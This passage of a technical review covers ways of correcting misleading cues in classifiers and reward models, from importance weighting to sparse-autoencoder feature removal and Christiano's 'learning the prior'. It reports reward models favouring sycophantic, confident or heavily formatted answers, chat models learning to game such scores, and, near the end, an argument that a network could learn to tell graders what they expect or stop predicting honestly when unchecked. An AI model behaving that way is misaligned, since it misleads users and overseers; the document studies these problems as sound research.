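The verdicts can also help decide when to stop training. Bender and colleagues keep the version of the classifier for which the teacher accepts the largest share of altered validation pictures as real changes of class. This avoids the problem with choosing by ordinary validation accuracy.

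### Why weights can fade

Even correct weights may have no lasting effect on a large network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of either class. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of the test pictures on average, slightly more than the 78% for networks with the same weights but different random starting points.

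A model with one feature can show why. Let x be 0 for a landbird and 1 for a waterbird, and let the model answer "waterbird" when x is above a boundary t. Its score is s · (x − t), where s grows with the size of the parameters. For an example that the model gets right by a wide margin, the usual loss is close to e to the power of minus that margin. If the waterbird has a weight of W and the landbird a weight of 1, the total loss is therefore about

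W · exp(−s(1 − t)) + exp(−s · t)

and the boundary that minimises it is

t = 1/2 − ln(W) / (2s)

On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land. With W = 62, the boundary moves as s grows:

| s | Boundary with equal weights | Boundary with W = 62 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.498 |

Once the model gets every training example right, it can always reduce the loss further by increasing s. The boundary then moves back to the midpoint, where it would have been without weights. With more features, the boundary approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which is the one farthest from the nearest examples. Its position depends on where the examples are, not on how heavily each one is weighted.

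In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account of the effect for fixed weights. Zhai and colleagues extended it to weights that change during training, including those in worst-group training, and proved a similar result for squared error. In their example, a linear model with 784 parameters learned from six pictures of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Each training step adds some multiple of each picture to the parameters. Only one combination of the pictures fits all six labels, so the model ends up with the same parameters whatever the weights, though the weights affect how it gets there.

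These proofs cover linear models and very wide networks, both trained indefinitely. Real networks can behave differently, but the same effect would explain why Sagawa and colleagues' method made no difference on CelebA under standard settings.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) traces the fading to the shape of the usual loss. That loss shrinks exponentially as an example's margin grows, so a fixed weight soon stops mattering. The paper proposes a loss that shrinks more slowly, like 1 divided by a power of the margin. In the one-feature model, a loss of 1/margin puts the boundary at

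t = 1 / (1 + √W)

which is 0.11 for W = 62, however large s becomes. If the loss is 1/margin², the boundary is at 0.20. The weight keeps its effect, but its strength now depends on which power someone chooses.

### When weights keep their effect

With the usual loss, anything that stops s from growing will preserve some of the weights' effect. A penalty on the squared parameters can do this. If the penalty held s at 10 in the example above, the boundary would stay at 0.29. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty restored part of the effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't restore it, probably because dropout doesn't discourage large parameters.

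However, the penalty has to be strong enough to prevent the network from fitting some of the training data, so that the example weights can affect which errors it makes. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a very wide network still fits the data almost perfectly, its answers will be close to those of one trained without example weights.

Stopping early works for a similar reason. Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognise paraphrases and found that the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. Practitioners usually stop after three or four, when the weights still affect the model. But Zhai and colleagues point out that in real applications, weighting often doesn't improve results significantly, even with early stopping.

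Both remedies make the strength of a correction depend on a setting unrelated to the person's judgement. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose the right penalty or stopping time for a given weight, but they don't have an answer. Discarding examples from the larger class did change their networks' predictions, so they suggest it as an alternative when data are plentiful.

**Retraining the last layer.** A network's last layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it often can't fit every example. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) shows that ordinary training on data like Waterbirds produces features for both the bird and the background, but the last layer relies too much on the background. The paper's method keeps the earlier layers fixed and trains a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

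If the groups are unequal, weights can work at this stage, but they may need to be larger than the group sizes suggest. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the best weight for a simple case with two classes, squared error and normally distributed features. Let π be the rare class's share of the data, r the ratio of the common class to the rare one, and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight that makes the two classes' error rates equal is

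r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ)

If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, r is 4, and the weight depends on δ as follows:

| Features per example (δ) | Best weight |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 13 |
| 0.4 or more | No finite weight is enough |

The usual weight of 4 is therefore right only when examples far outnumber features. In experiments on celebrity portraits, smaller training sets also needed larger weights.

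In this setting, weighting is also better than discarding examples. With δ at 0.2 and reasonably distinct classes, Stromberg and colleagues' formulas give an error rate of 5.5% for the best weight and 9.1% for discarding examples until the classes are the same size. Byrd and Lipton's advice to discard examples suits models that can fit all their training data, while this result applies to models that can't.

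Hill and colleagues investigated why retraining the last layer works even on some unbalanced data. The more even representation of groups in the retraining data explained this better than their first hypothesis, that retraining led to the maximum-margin boundary. The last layer approached that boundary extremely slowly, and retraining didn't help when the retraining data were as unbalanced as the original training set.

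The same explanation applies to Automatic Feature Reweighting, which infers weights from the model's errors. It gives each example a weight proportional to exp(−γ · p), where p is the original model's probability for the correct label. With γ = 5, an example with p = 0.1 gets 70 times the weight of one with p = 0.95. Hill and colleagues found that the method works mainly because these weights make the groups more equal. The method needs no description of the failure, but it can't distinguish a waterbird in a forest from a picture that is hard for another reason, such as blur.

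Retraining the last layer can't recover information that the earlier layers have discarded. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore trained the new classifier on features selected from every layer, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

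## How are such judgements applied to large language models?

A chat model's answer has no single correct label, so developers train on comparisons. They show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. A reward model learns to predict these preferences as a score, and further training makes the chat model produce answers with higher scores. A person's judgement about a misleading cue can influence training through this reward, or through the model's internal features if the person examines what a feature responds to and decides whether it is needed for the task.

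### How a preference for length enters the score

Let r be the score that the reward model gives an answer. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function. The loss on each pair is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose people compare pairs of equally good answers, one of them 100 words longer, and choose the longer one 60% of the time. The loss is lowest when the longer answer scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points more. Suppose also that a correct answer scores 1 point more than a wrong one of the same length, which means people prefer it 73% of the time. If the score rises in proportion to length, a wrong answer 300 words longer than the correct one scores 0.2 points more.

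Training a chat model on this score amplifies the preference. The usual objective rewards high scores and penalises departures from the original model, with a coefficient β that sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If β is 0.1, the extra 0.41 points multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 58, although people preferred it by only three to two.

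A small number of biased comparisons can give a reward model a strong preference for certain formatting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports training a reward model on 71,600 ordinary pairs and a small number of artificial ones. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the two answers were identical except that the preferred one was in bold. In another 1.4%, the preferred one was formatted as a list. The reward model then preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. The artificial pairs probably had this much influence because formatting was the only difference the model could use to lower its loss on them. Filtering out format-biased pairs reduced the preference but made the reward model substantially worse on a standard benchmark.

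### Finding the cues

Commonly used reward models have similar preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models that judge answers, and found that they preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%. Across all the cues tested, the models disagreed with most people in 39.4% of evaluations. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five strong reward models and found problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy, despite earlier work on correcting them. It also found preferences for the styles of particular models and for answers in particular positions.

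When a reward model disagrees with people, the disagreement shows that the model made an error, but not which feature of the answers caused it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a procedure for testing the cause, which starts with 50 pairs of answers and proposes explanations for the reward model's choices. It keeps an explanation only if the model disagreed with the human preference and if changing the proposed feature, in both directions, affected the scores as expected.

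The same cue can be associated with the preferred answer in one dataset and the rejected answer in another. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first stages of UNMASK to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, length and formatting were mostly associated with the rejected answer. In the safety part, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so a person might want the reward model to keep using that cue.

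### When the reward model hardly needs the picture

Some reward models score answers to questions about pictures. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained such models on three preference datasets and tested each on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on data from the same source as the training set and 68.1% on data from the other sources. When the researchers removed the pictures from both training and testing, accuracy on the same source fell by only 1.2 points.

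A model could evidently identify most of the preferred answers from the text alone. In one dataset, POVID, the rejected answers were correct answers with false details inserted, and the reward model could learn to recognise the insertions. A model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID's test set but only 47.8% on one of the other test sets. Length was also part of the problem. The preferred answer was the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's pairs but in 67.8% of another dataset's. Yet text-only models remained accurate on test sets balanced for length, so correcting for length would not have been enough.

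Li, Wen and colleagues turned the judgement that the picture should matter into example weights. They trained a second reward model on the text alone, alongside the main one, and gave each pair the weight

(text-only loss) / (text-only loss + main loss)

If the main loss is 0.5, a pair that is easy for the text-only model, with a loss of 0.05, gets a weight of 0.09, and a pair with a text-only loss of 2 gets a weight of 0.8. Average accuracy on the other sources rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the same source fell from 91.4% to 90.2%.

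The weights also helped when the reward model chose the best of 64 answers. On one benchmark, the chat model scored 43.4 without this selection. Using an ordinary reward model trained on the third dataset to choose lowered the score to 39.9, while using the reweighted one raised it to 44.5. The method doesn't require anyone to name the cues in the text, but it can't detect a misleading cue in the picture.

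### A penalty on length can produce overconfidence

Once someone has named a cue, the simplest correction is to subtract it from the reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer and trained the model four times at each of three values of λ.

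| | No penalty | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate, although its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score confident answers highly. As in UrbanCars, reducing reliance on one cue left the others available.

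Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another cue, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. Training changes which answers the chat model produces, and the same corrected reward can have good or bad effects depending on the model being trained.

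They also retested a published correction for length. It reduced the average correlation between score and length over a whole set of prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, but after the correction the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers within individual prompts. Using the corrected scores to select answers to maths problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model. The simple correction that Fein and colleagues proposed did better, improving the selected answers for four of five reward models.

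Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a model on the corrected reward, or using it to select answers, and then measuring several cues in the results. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to rule out a shift to another cue. Sycophancy is one cue worth measuring. They analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty could favour sycophancy. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy.

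Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They prove that the factors behind people's intended preferences can be recovered from data under certain assumptions about how the data arose. The two results are compatible because preference data alone can't confirm such assumptions.

### Reading what a feature responds to

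It is easy to count tokens but harder to measure a cue such as gender, which a text can reveal in many ways. An alternative is to look for the cue inside the model. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as

activations = Σᵢ fᵢ · vᵢ + constant + error

Each vᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ is how strongly it is present. Most of these strengths are zero for any given word. The directions, which researchers call features, often correspond to things people can recognise. The whole set is called a feature dictionary.

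Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features in a method called SHIFT:

1. Train a classifier on top of a language model.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's accuracy depends on each feature, and list the most influential ones.
3. Read the texts that activate each feature most, along with the words it makes more or less likely, and decide whether the feature is relevant to the task.
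4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still removed.

The researchers tested SHIFT on the task of telling professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so there were no counterexamples to give more weight. They inspected 67 features and removed 55. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The second column shows how often the classifier's answers matched gender, where 50% is ideal.

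| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with retraining performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced data. When Marks and colleagues used balanced data instead of human judgements to choose the 55 features most responsible for predicting gender, worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%, so the human judgements were informative. They could not apply SHIFT to neurons because almost none of the neurons made sense to them, unlike the image neurons that people judged for CRAYON.

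The test favoured SHIFT because the researchers who judged the features had built the dataset and knew that gender was the misleading cue. The language model, Pythia-70M, was also tiny by current standards.

SHIFT removes features after the classifier has learned to use them. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes a concept's representation during training. Training then has to lower the loss in some other way, so the model has less opportunity to learn the unwanted link.

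### What will a preference dataset teach?

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used features to inspect preference data before training on it. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, an open dataset from the Olmo project. They trained the model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not need a separate reward model. DPO makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the original model.

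A large dictionary may split one concept into many narrow features, so Bhalla and colleagues first group features that tend to be active together. They then sort the pairs of answers by topic, using the features in both answers and ignoring which one people preferred. For each pair, a feature scores +1 if it appears only in the chosen answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. They average these scores over a group of features and compare the average inside a topic with the average elsewhere.

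Suppose refusal features appear only in the chosen answer in 10% of pairs about dangerous requests, and only in the rejected answer in 40%. The average is −0.30. If the average is +0.05 in the rest of the data, the difference is −0.35, which suggests that training on the data makes the model refuse less often when a request is dangerous. Comparing topics matters because chosen answers may be longer and so contain more features of every kind. The method keeps a difference only if it has the same sign in both halves of the data.

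A second version starts from the prompts and identifies which features distinguish chosen from rejected answers for a given kind of prompt. In both versions, a language model describes each group, and a person reads the descriptions and examples to decide what the chat model should not learn.

Bhalla and colleagues checked the predictions by training the model and comparing its answers before and after. The first version's predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed. The second version's explained 58%, partly because many kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data. The method correctly predicted that Dolci would make the model comply with more harmful requests. It also found examples that rewarded questionable fan fiction, flattering replies to physics theories, recognising benchmark questions, and adding links to answers on sensitive topics.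 Most of those links were invented.

### Explaining a concept away

Bhalla and colleagues "explain away" unwanted concepts to stop the model from learning them. They treat the reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept that people seemed to prefer. If something else already accounts for a concept during training, the model does not need to learn it.

Suppose a model uses bold text in 20% of its answers, and the training data would raise this to 60%. The odds would increase sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.5. Now suppose every training prompt includes an instruction to use bold text, but prompts after training do not. The table shows what would happen if the model's learned change carried over fully to prompts without the instruction.

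| Effect of the instruction on the odds | Bold text with the instruction, before training | Change left to learn | Bold text after training, without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | × 6 | 60% |
| × 3 | 43% | × 2 | 33% |
| × 6 | 60% | None | 20% |
| × 12 | 75% | ÷ 2 | 11% |

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the behaviour one wants to prevent. Because the instruction already elicits the behaviour, the model does not need to learn it. The result still depends on the strength of the instruction, a number that nobody sets directly.

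In Bhalla and colleagues' account, three other methods do the same job at different points:

- **Preventative steering**, from work on "persona vectors" by Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), adds the concept's direction to the model's activations during training. The activations already express the concept, so the parameters don't have to change to produce it.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts λ times a score for the concept from the reward. The score can come from a feature or from a simple classifier that reads the activations.
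- **Data filtering** removes the words or examples in which the concept explains the preference.

Concept ablation fine-tuning belongs to the same family, but it removes the concept from the activations, whereas preventative steering adds it.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested these ideas by planting traits in the data. For each trait, they altered the training examples for 5% of the prompts. One trait was mentioning goblins, which the trained model did in half its answers to a set of benchmark questions. All four methods substantially reduced the planted traits overall, although filtering out individual words worked less well for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness.

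### What else changes?

The methods were less precise on Dolci's own faults. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one element of style at a time: bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules or dashes. Reward shaping and word filtering reduced the overall use of these elements most reliably, usually with little loss of general ability. But every method also reduced untargeted elements. A classifier trained to detect one element often responded to elaborate formatting in general. Corrections based on dictionary features were more specific but weaker, perhaps because the dictionary split bold text into several features and the correction covered only some of them.

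Reward shaping worked best for refusals. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers left it out of the results.

Bhalla and colleagues first tried to strengthen refusals through steering, by adding the refusal direction while the model trained on the chosen answers. The direction instead became less effective at producing refusals, as though training had compensated for it. They got better results by adding it while the model trained on the rejected answers. Many of the rejected answers were refusals, and the added direction accounted for those refusals, so the model did not learn from them that refusing was bad.

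The narrowest faults were the hardest to correct. On average, the best method for each fault reduced flattery about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognition of benchmarks and invented links, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. The questionable fan fiction persisted even after the researchers filtered out the examples they could find. They suggest that an earlier stage of training had already taught the model to write it, and that related examples then strengthened the behaviour. Flattery was already common before DPO. Increasing λ hardly changed it but eventually reduced the model's general ability.

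### Removing formatting features from a reward model

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *SteerRM*, which removes internal features from reward models. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one in plain text and the other with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. They looked for features that were consistently more active on the formatted version, and set the top ten to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. The method relied on the human judgement that formatting should not affect the score, so nobody had to judge the features one by one.

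They compared this with a cruder correction that subtracts the average difference in activations between formatted and plain answers. The table shows the average accuracy (%) across six reward models.

| Formatting favours | Original | Ten features removed | Average difference subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better answer | 88.1 | 83.0 | 41.7 |
| Neither answer | 74.2 | 73.1 | 52.1 |
| The worse answer | 46.2 | 53.5 | 60.8 |

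Removing the features reduced the gap between the top and bottom rows from about 42 points to 30, so much of style's influence remained. The cruder correction badly damaged the models. Two of them switched from favouring formatted answers to favouring plain ones, and chose correctly only about 20% of the time when formatting favoured the better answer.

By these figures, removing the features improves accuracy only if formatting points to the worse answer in more than about 41% of the comparisons where it differs. Ordinary answers may not reach that rate, but a chat model trained on the scores can learn to add formatting to weak answers, which would raise it.

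### Do labels and removals carry over?

People deciding which features to remove usually rely on a label or a few examples, and these can mislead. Sun, Yu and colleagues describe a feature that a language model had labelled as marking the key attributes of items or concepts. In the examples shown, it was active on the asterisks that produce bold type. Someone who read only the label might have kept the feature because it seemed to concern content.

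Judges can also disagree about the same feature. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT with a language model as the judge and compared its ratings with their own on 60 examples. Even after they adjusted the judge's instructions, agreement was 0.44 on whether features related to gender and 0.58 on whether they related to profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge tended to miss real connections, which in SHIFT means removing features that the task needs.

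Removing the same features can also affect related models differently. Sun, Yu and colleagues took the formatting features they had found in one reward model and removed them from five others built on the same language model. All five became more accurate on comparisons where formatting favoured the worse answer. But Tulu, one of the five, fell from 91.9% to 54.2% accuracy on comparisons where formatting favoured the better answer, and from 66.5% to 60.0% overall. Removing the features found in Tulu itself had raised its overall accuracy to 68.1%. The models apparently shared the features but relied on them to different degrees.

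Even for a single model, training the dictionary again from a different random starting point produces different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its closest match in another dictionary. The experiments used DINOv2 and SigLIP, which process images, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches.

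Two features can point in the same direction and still respond to different parts of a picture. Li measures the difference between what they add to the activations as

1 + r² − 2 · r · c · ρ

where c is the similarity of their directions, ρ is the similarity of their patterns of activity, and r is their relative strength. If the directions and strengths are identical but ρ is only 0.5, the difference is 1, four times the limit. This measure predicted whether a pair would pass with at most 1.3% errors on the first set of test images, and is cheaper than running the rest of the model. Someone who retrains a dictionary could use it to see which earlier verdicts still apply.

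### Telling the model which cue to ignore

A person can also state the correction in the prompt each time they use the model, but the model may not follow it reliably. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That!*, trained models to follow instructions to focus on one feature or ignore another. After this training, a user can name a different feature for each question without changing the model's parameters again.

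In one task, the model had to decide how two sentences were related, and the researchers assigned one of the possible answers to each genre. The target was the genre's assigned answer when the model was instructed to focus on genre, and the true answer when it was instructed to ignore genre. Genre and true answer were independent in the training data, so the model had to use the instruction to succeed in both cases.

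The trained models followed the instructions well, including in tests where genre and the true answer were strongly correlated. When told to ignore genre, they were right more than 80% of the time on genres that had not appeared in training. Rewording the instructions made little difference. In a second task, about social stereotypes, Lamb and colleagues trained models on six kinds of bias, such as those related to gender identity, and tested them on three more. The models were about as accurate on the new kinds as on those used in training.

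This method needs no penalty coefficient, but the user can't specify how much a cue should count. It requires training examples with known cues, and the user still has to know which cue to name. Lamb and colleagues found no significant loss in ability to follow ordinary instructions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by at most 0.8 points. That is weak evidence that the training did no harm, because the two models tested scored only about 30% before it, and guessing gives 25%.

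## Could the model be trained on the person's expectations instead of corrections?

Nearly all of these corrections start from a fault someone has noticed or a cue someone can name. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) proposed starting earlier, with what a person would expect before seeing the model make any mistakes. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Beth Barnes (2021) explained a simplified version of the idea, based on work with Christiano at OpenAI.

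Barnes's example is a classifier that learns dog breeds from photographs in which every husky is on snow, then has to classify photographs in which some huskies are on grass. The training data fit the hypothesis that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that a picture shows a husky if its bottom half contains a lot of white pixels. A network may learn the white-pixel rule, which a person would think absurd even without knowing what a husky looks like.

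On this view, the network relies on snow because its prior gives too much probability to hypotheses that no person would take seriously. Penalising its use of snow wouldn't fix the prior, so the network would be just as likely to learn an equally odd rule about sledges or the colour of the sky.

### Why the network's prior might be dangerous

A network has a prior even if nobody chooses one. Christiano points out that training may favour the model with the smallest parameters, the one that gradient descent finds most easily, or the one that best withstands dropout. None of these preferences closely matches what a person would believe after studying the data. As a result, networks need more data than they should and can generalise in ways that people don't want.

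Christiano considers this a safety problem as well as a source of ordinary errors. One concern is that when nobody can check the answers to a question, training can reward only answers that look right to graders. A rule for producing such answers may be simpler than a rule for producing true ones, so a network that favours simple rules could learn to tell people what they expect to hear.

Another concern is that a learner with a poor prior can improve by learning a better one. Christiano compares this to a programming language in which every character must be typed ten times. The easiest way to write a long program might be to write an interpreter for a better language first. Similarly, a network might come to contain a system that does its own reasoning about the world. If that system makes good predictions only as a means to some other goal, it could stop making them when nobody can check.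 Christiano was unsure how serious these problems would be in practice. The argument is theoretical, and the case for correcting the husky classifier doesn't depend on it.

### From forecasts to a readable hypothesis

Christiano builds up the method from easier cases. Suppose someone has past questions with known answers and wants to forecast the answers to new ones. If there are only a few of each, a person can study the past questions and make the forecasts without machine learning.

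If there are too many new questions for people to forecast, they can forecast a random sample, and a network can learn to predict what they would say about the rest. The network still has its strange prior, but its task is easier because people have already worked out what the past implies about the new questions. It only has to generalize from the sampled questions to others of the same kind.

The difficult case is when the past data are also too large for anyone to study. Christiano's solution is to search for a written hypothesis, z, that a person can use in place of the data. For the dog classifier, z would be a set of instructions for recognising each breed. In Barnes's version, the procedure is roughly as follows:

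1. Ask people how plausible various hypotheses are, and train a model to predict their answers.
2. Show people a training photograph and a hypothesis, and ask how likely each label would be if the hypothesis were true. Train a model to predict these answers too.
3. Use the two models to search for the hypothesis with the highest score, and collect new answers from people as the search moves to new hypotheses.
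4. Give the best hypothesis to people and ask them to label a random sample of the new photographs.
5. Train a network to imitate those labels, and use it on the remaining photographs.

The score in the third step is

log Prior(z) + Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

where Prior(z) is the probability people give to the hypothesis, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability they give to the correct label of photograph i if they accept it. By Bayes' rule, this is the logarithm of the hypothesis's probability after seeing all the data, apart from a constant, provided that the labels are independent once z is known. People therefore never have to consider more than one photograph at a time, yet the result approximates what they would believe if they had studied millions.

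A hypothesis can also express uncertainty, as in Christiano's example that a disease's reproduction number lies between 2 and 3. In that case, the first term measures how far z departs from people's initial beliefs.

### Scoring two hypotheses about huskies

The following numbers are invented. Suppose people give the wolf-like dog hypothesis a prior probability of 0.01 and the white-pixel rule a prior of 0.00001. The table shows the total score, using natural logarithms, for different numbers of training photographs. A score closer to zero is better.

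| Photographs | Probability of each correct label, wolf-like dog | Probability of each correct label, white pixels | Score, wolf-like dog | Score, white pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −9.7 | −16.6 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −15.1 | −16.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −110.0 | −62.8 |

In the first row, both hypotheses predict the labels equally well, so only the prior separates them. It favors the wolf-like dog hypothesis by a factor of 1,000, which is 6.9 in natural log units, and the margin would be the same with a million photographs. People therefore label a husky on grass as a husky, and the network learns to do the same.

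Nobody had to choose a penalty coefficient, because the score adds one log probability to others and both parts therefore have the same unit. Nobody had to list misleading cues either. The white-pixel rule scores lower because it is implausible, as would any other absurd rule that fitted the labels equally well, including one that a network might switch to after someone penalised the snow.

A commenter on Barnes's post gave an example about battles. An army of 50 beat an army of 5, and an army of 150 beat an army of 15. Three rules fit these results: the larger army always wins, an even-numbered army always beats an odd-numbered one, or an army is sure to win only if it is exactly ten times as large. The rules differ on a battle of 50 against 10. People can choose between them without having thought of odd and even numbers as a misleading cue.

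The other rows of the table show a weakness. People can tell whether a picture is white more easily than whether a dog looks like a wolf, so they may apply the white-pixel rule more confidently. If that raises the probability of each correct label from 0.90 to 0.95, the absurd rule overtakes the sensible one after about 128 photographs. Relevance feedback had the same problem, since enough data could outweigh an expert's judgement that the water was irrelevant.

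A better hypothesis could solve this. z might be "a husky is a large, wolf-like dog, and in this collection every husky happens to be on snow". People would probably find this reasonable, and it would help them label the training photographs as confidently as they would with the white-pixel rule. They would also know not to apply the part about snow to a different collection. But the search has to find such a hypothesis, and people have to use it as intended.

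### How plausible is a whole book?

The method replaces the penalty coefficient with a probability that people must supply. One commenter on Barnes's post objected that people are very bad at giving prior probabilities even to simple statements, and that this is the main reason for doing science. The reply was that science mostly collects more data and still needs a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit the data. If people came to think the network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it.

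Barnes suggests asking people which of two hypotheses is more likely, since it is unreasonable to expect them to state the probability directly. This question is easier, but the answers still need calibrating. In the example, only the ratio between the priors, 1,000 to 1, affects which hypothesis wins. A person who is sure that one hypothesis is more plausible may have no idea whether the ratio is 10 or 10,000.

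The probability of a long hypothesis is even harder to judge. If z contains 1,000 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 0.00004. A careful guide to dog breeds could therefore have almost as low a prior as the white-pixel rule. The guide could still score higher overall if its details helped people predict enough labels, but the comparison would depend on very small probabilities that nobody can judge by intuition.

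The claims in a real guide would not be independent, so multiplying their probabilities would be wrong. Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger examined this problem in a 2022 technical note. They considered a hypothesis so large that people could see it only through a language model's statements about it, and asked whether judgements about a few statements at a time could determine the probability of the whole hypothesis.

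A fair four-sided die shows the difficulty. The claims "the result is 1 or 2", "the result is 1 or 3" and "the result is 2 or 3" each have a probability of 1/2, and any two are true together with a probability of 1/4, but all three can never be true at once. If the last claim is replaced with "the result is 1 or 4", every claim and every pair keeps the same probability, but all three are now true together with a probability of 1/4. Someone who could judge only one or two claims at a time therefore could not tell a possible theory from a contradictory one.

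It might help if each statement depended on only a few others, but Irving gave a reason to doubt this. A language model can change a sentence about huskies into one about ripe tomatoes through a long series of small steps. Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours, but the first and last are almost independent, so there is no natural place to divide the statements into separate groups that people could judge one by one. Irving still hoped that judgements about small sets of statements might be enough under some weaker assumption, but left that question open.

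### When the hypothesis is too long to read

A few pages of instructions are unlikely to contain everything a large network learns. Christiano acknowledges that forecasts based on them would be worse than those of a person who had spent years practising on the data. Finding z could also be much harder than ordinary network training. If the method costs too much or performs too poorly, developers will not use it.

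Christiano therefore imagined z as a library that no one person would read. Two AI systems could debate what to predict about a case, assuming everything in the library was true, and quote short passages for a person to judge. The library wouldn't have to exist in full, because another model could produce any part of it on request.

In the comments on the post, a reader, jon_crescent, asked whether the data must have a small core, as the laws of physics summarise the movements of the planets. Christiano replied that a network's parameters are already a condensed version of its data, so z might need to be about as large as the network. His main reservation was that z might then have to look a lot like the network's parameters, and that the proposal might only restate the original problem.

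Barnes also objects that a search over text has no gradient to follow, and that some knowledge may be almost impossible to put into words. People recognise dogs largely without words, and it is probably easier to teach them with examples than with written instructions. It is even less clear how written instructions could help someone predict how proteins fold.

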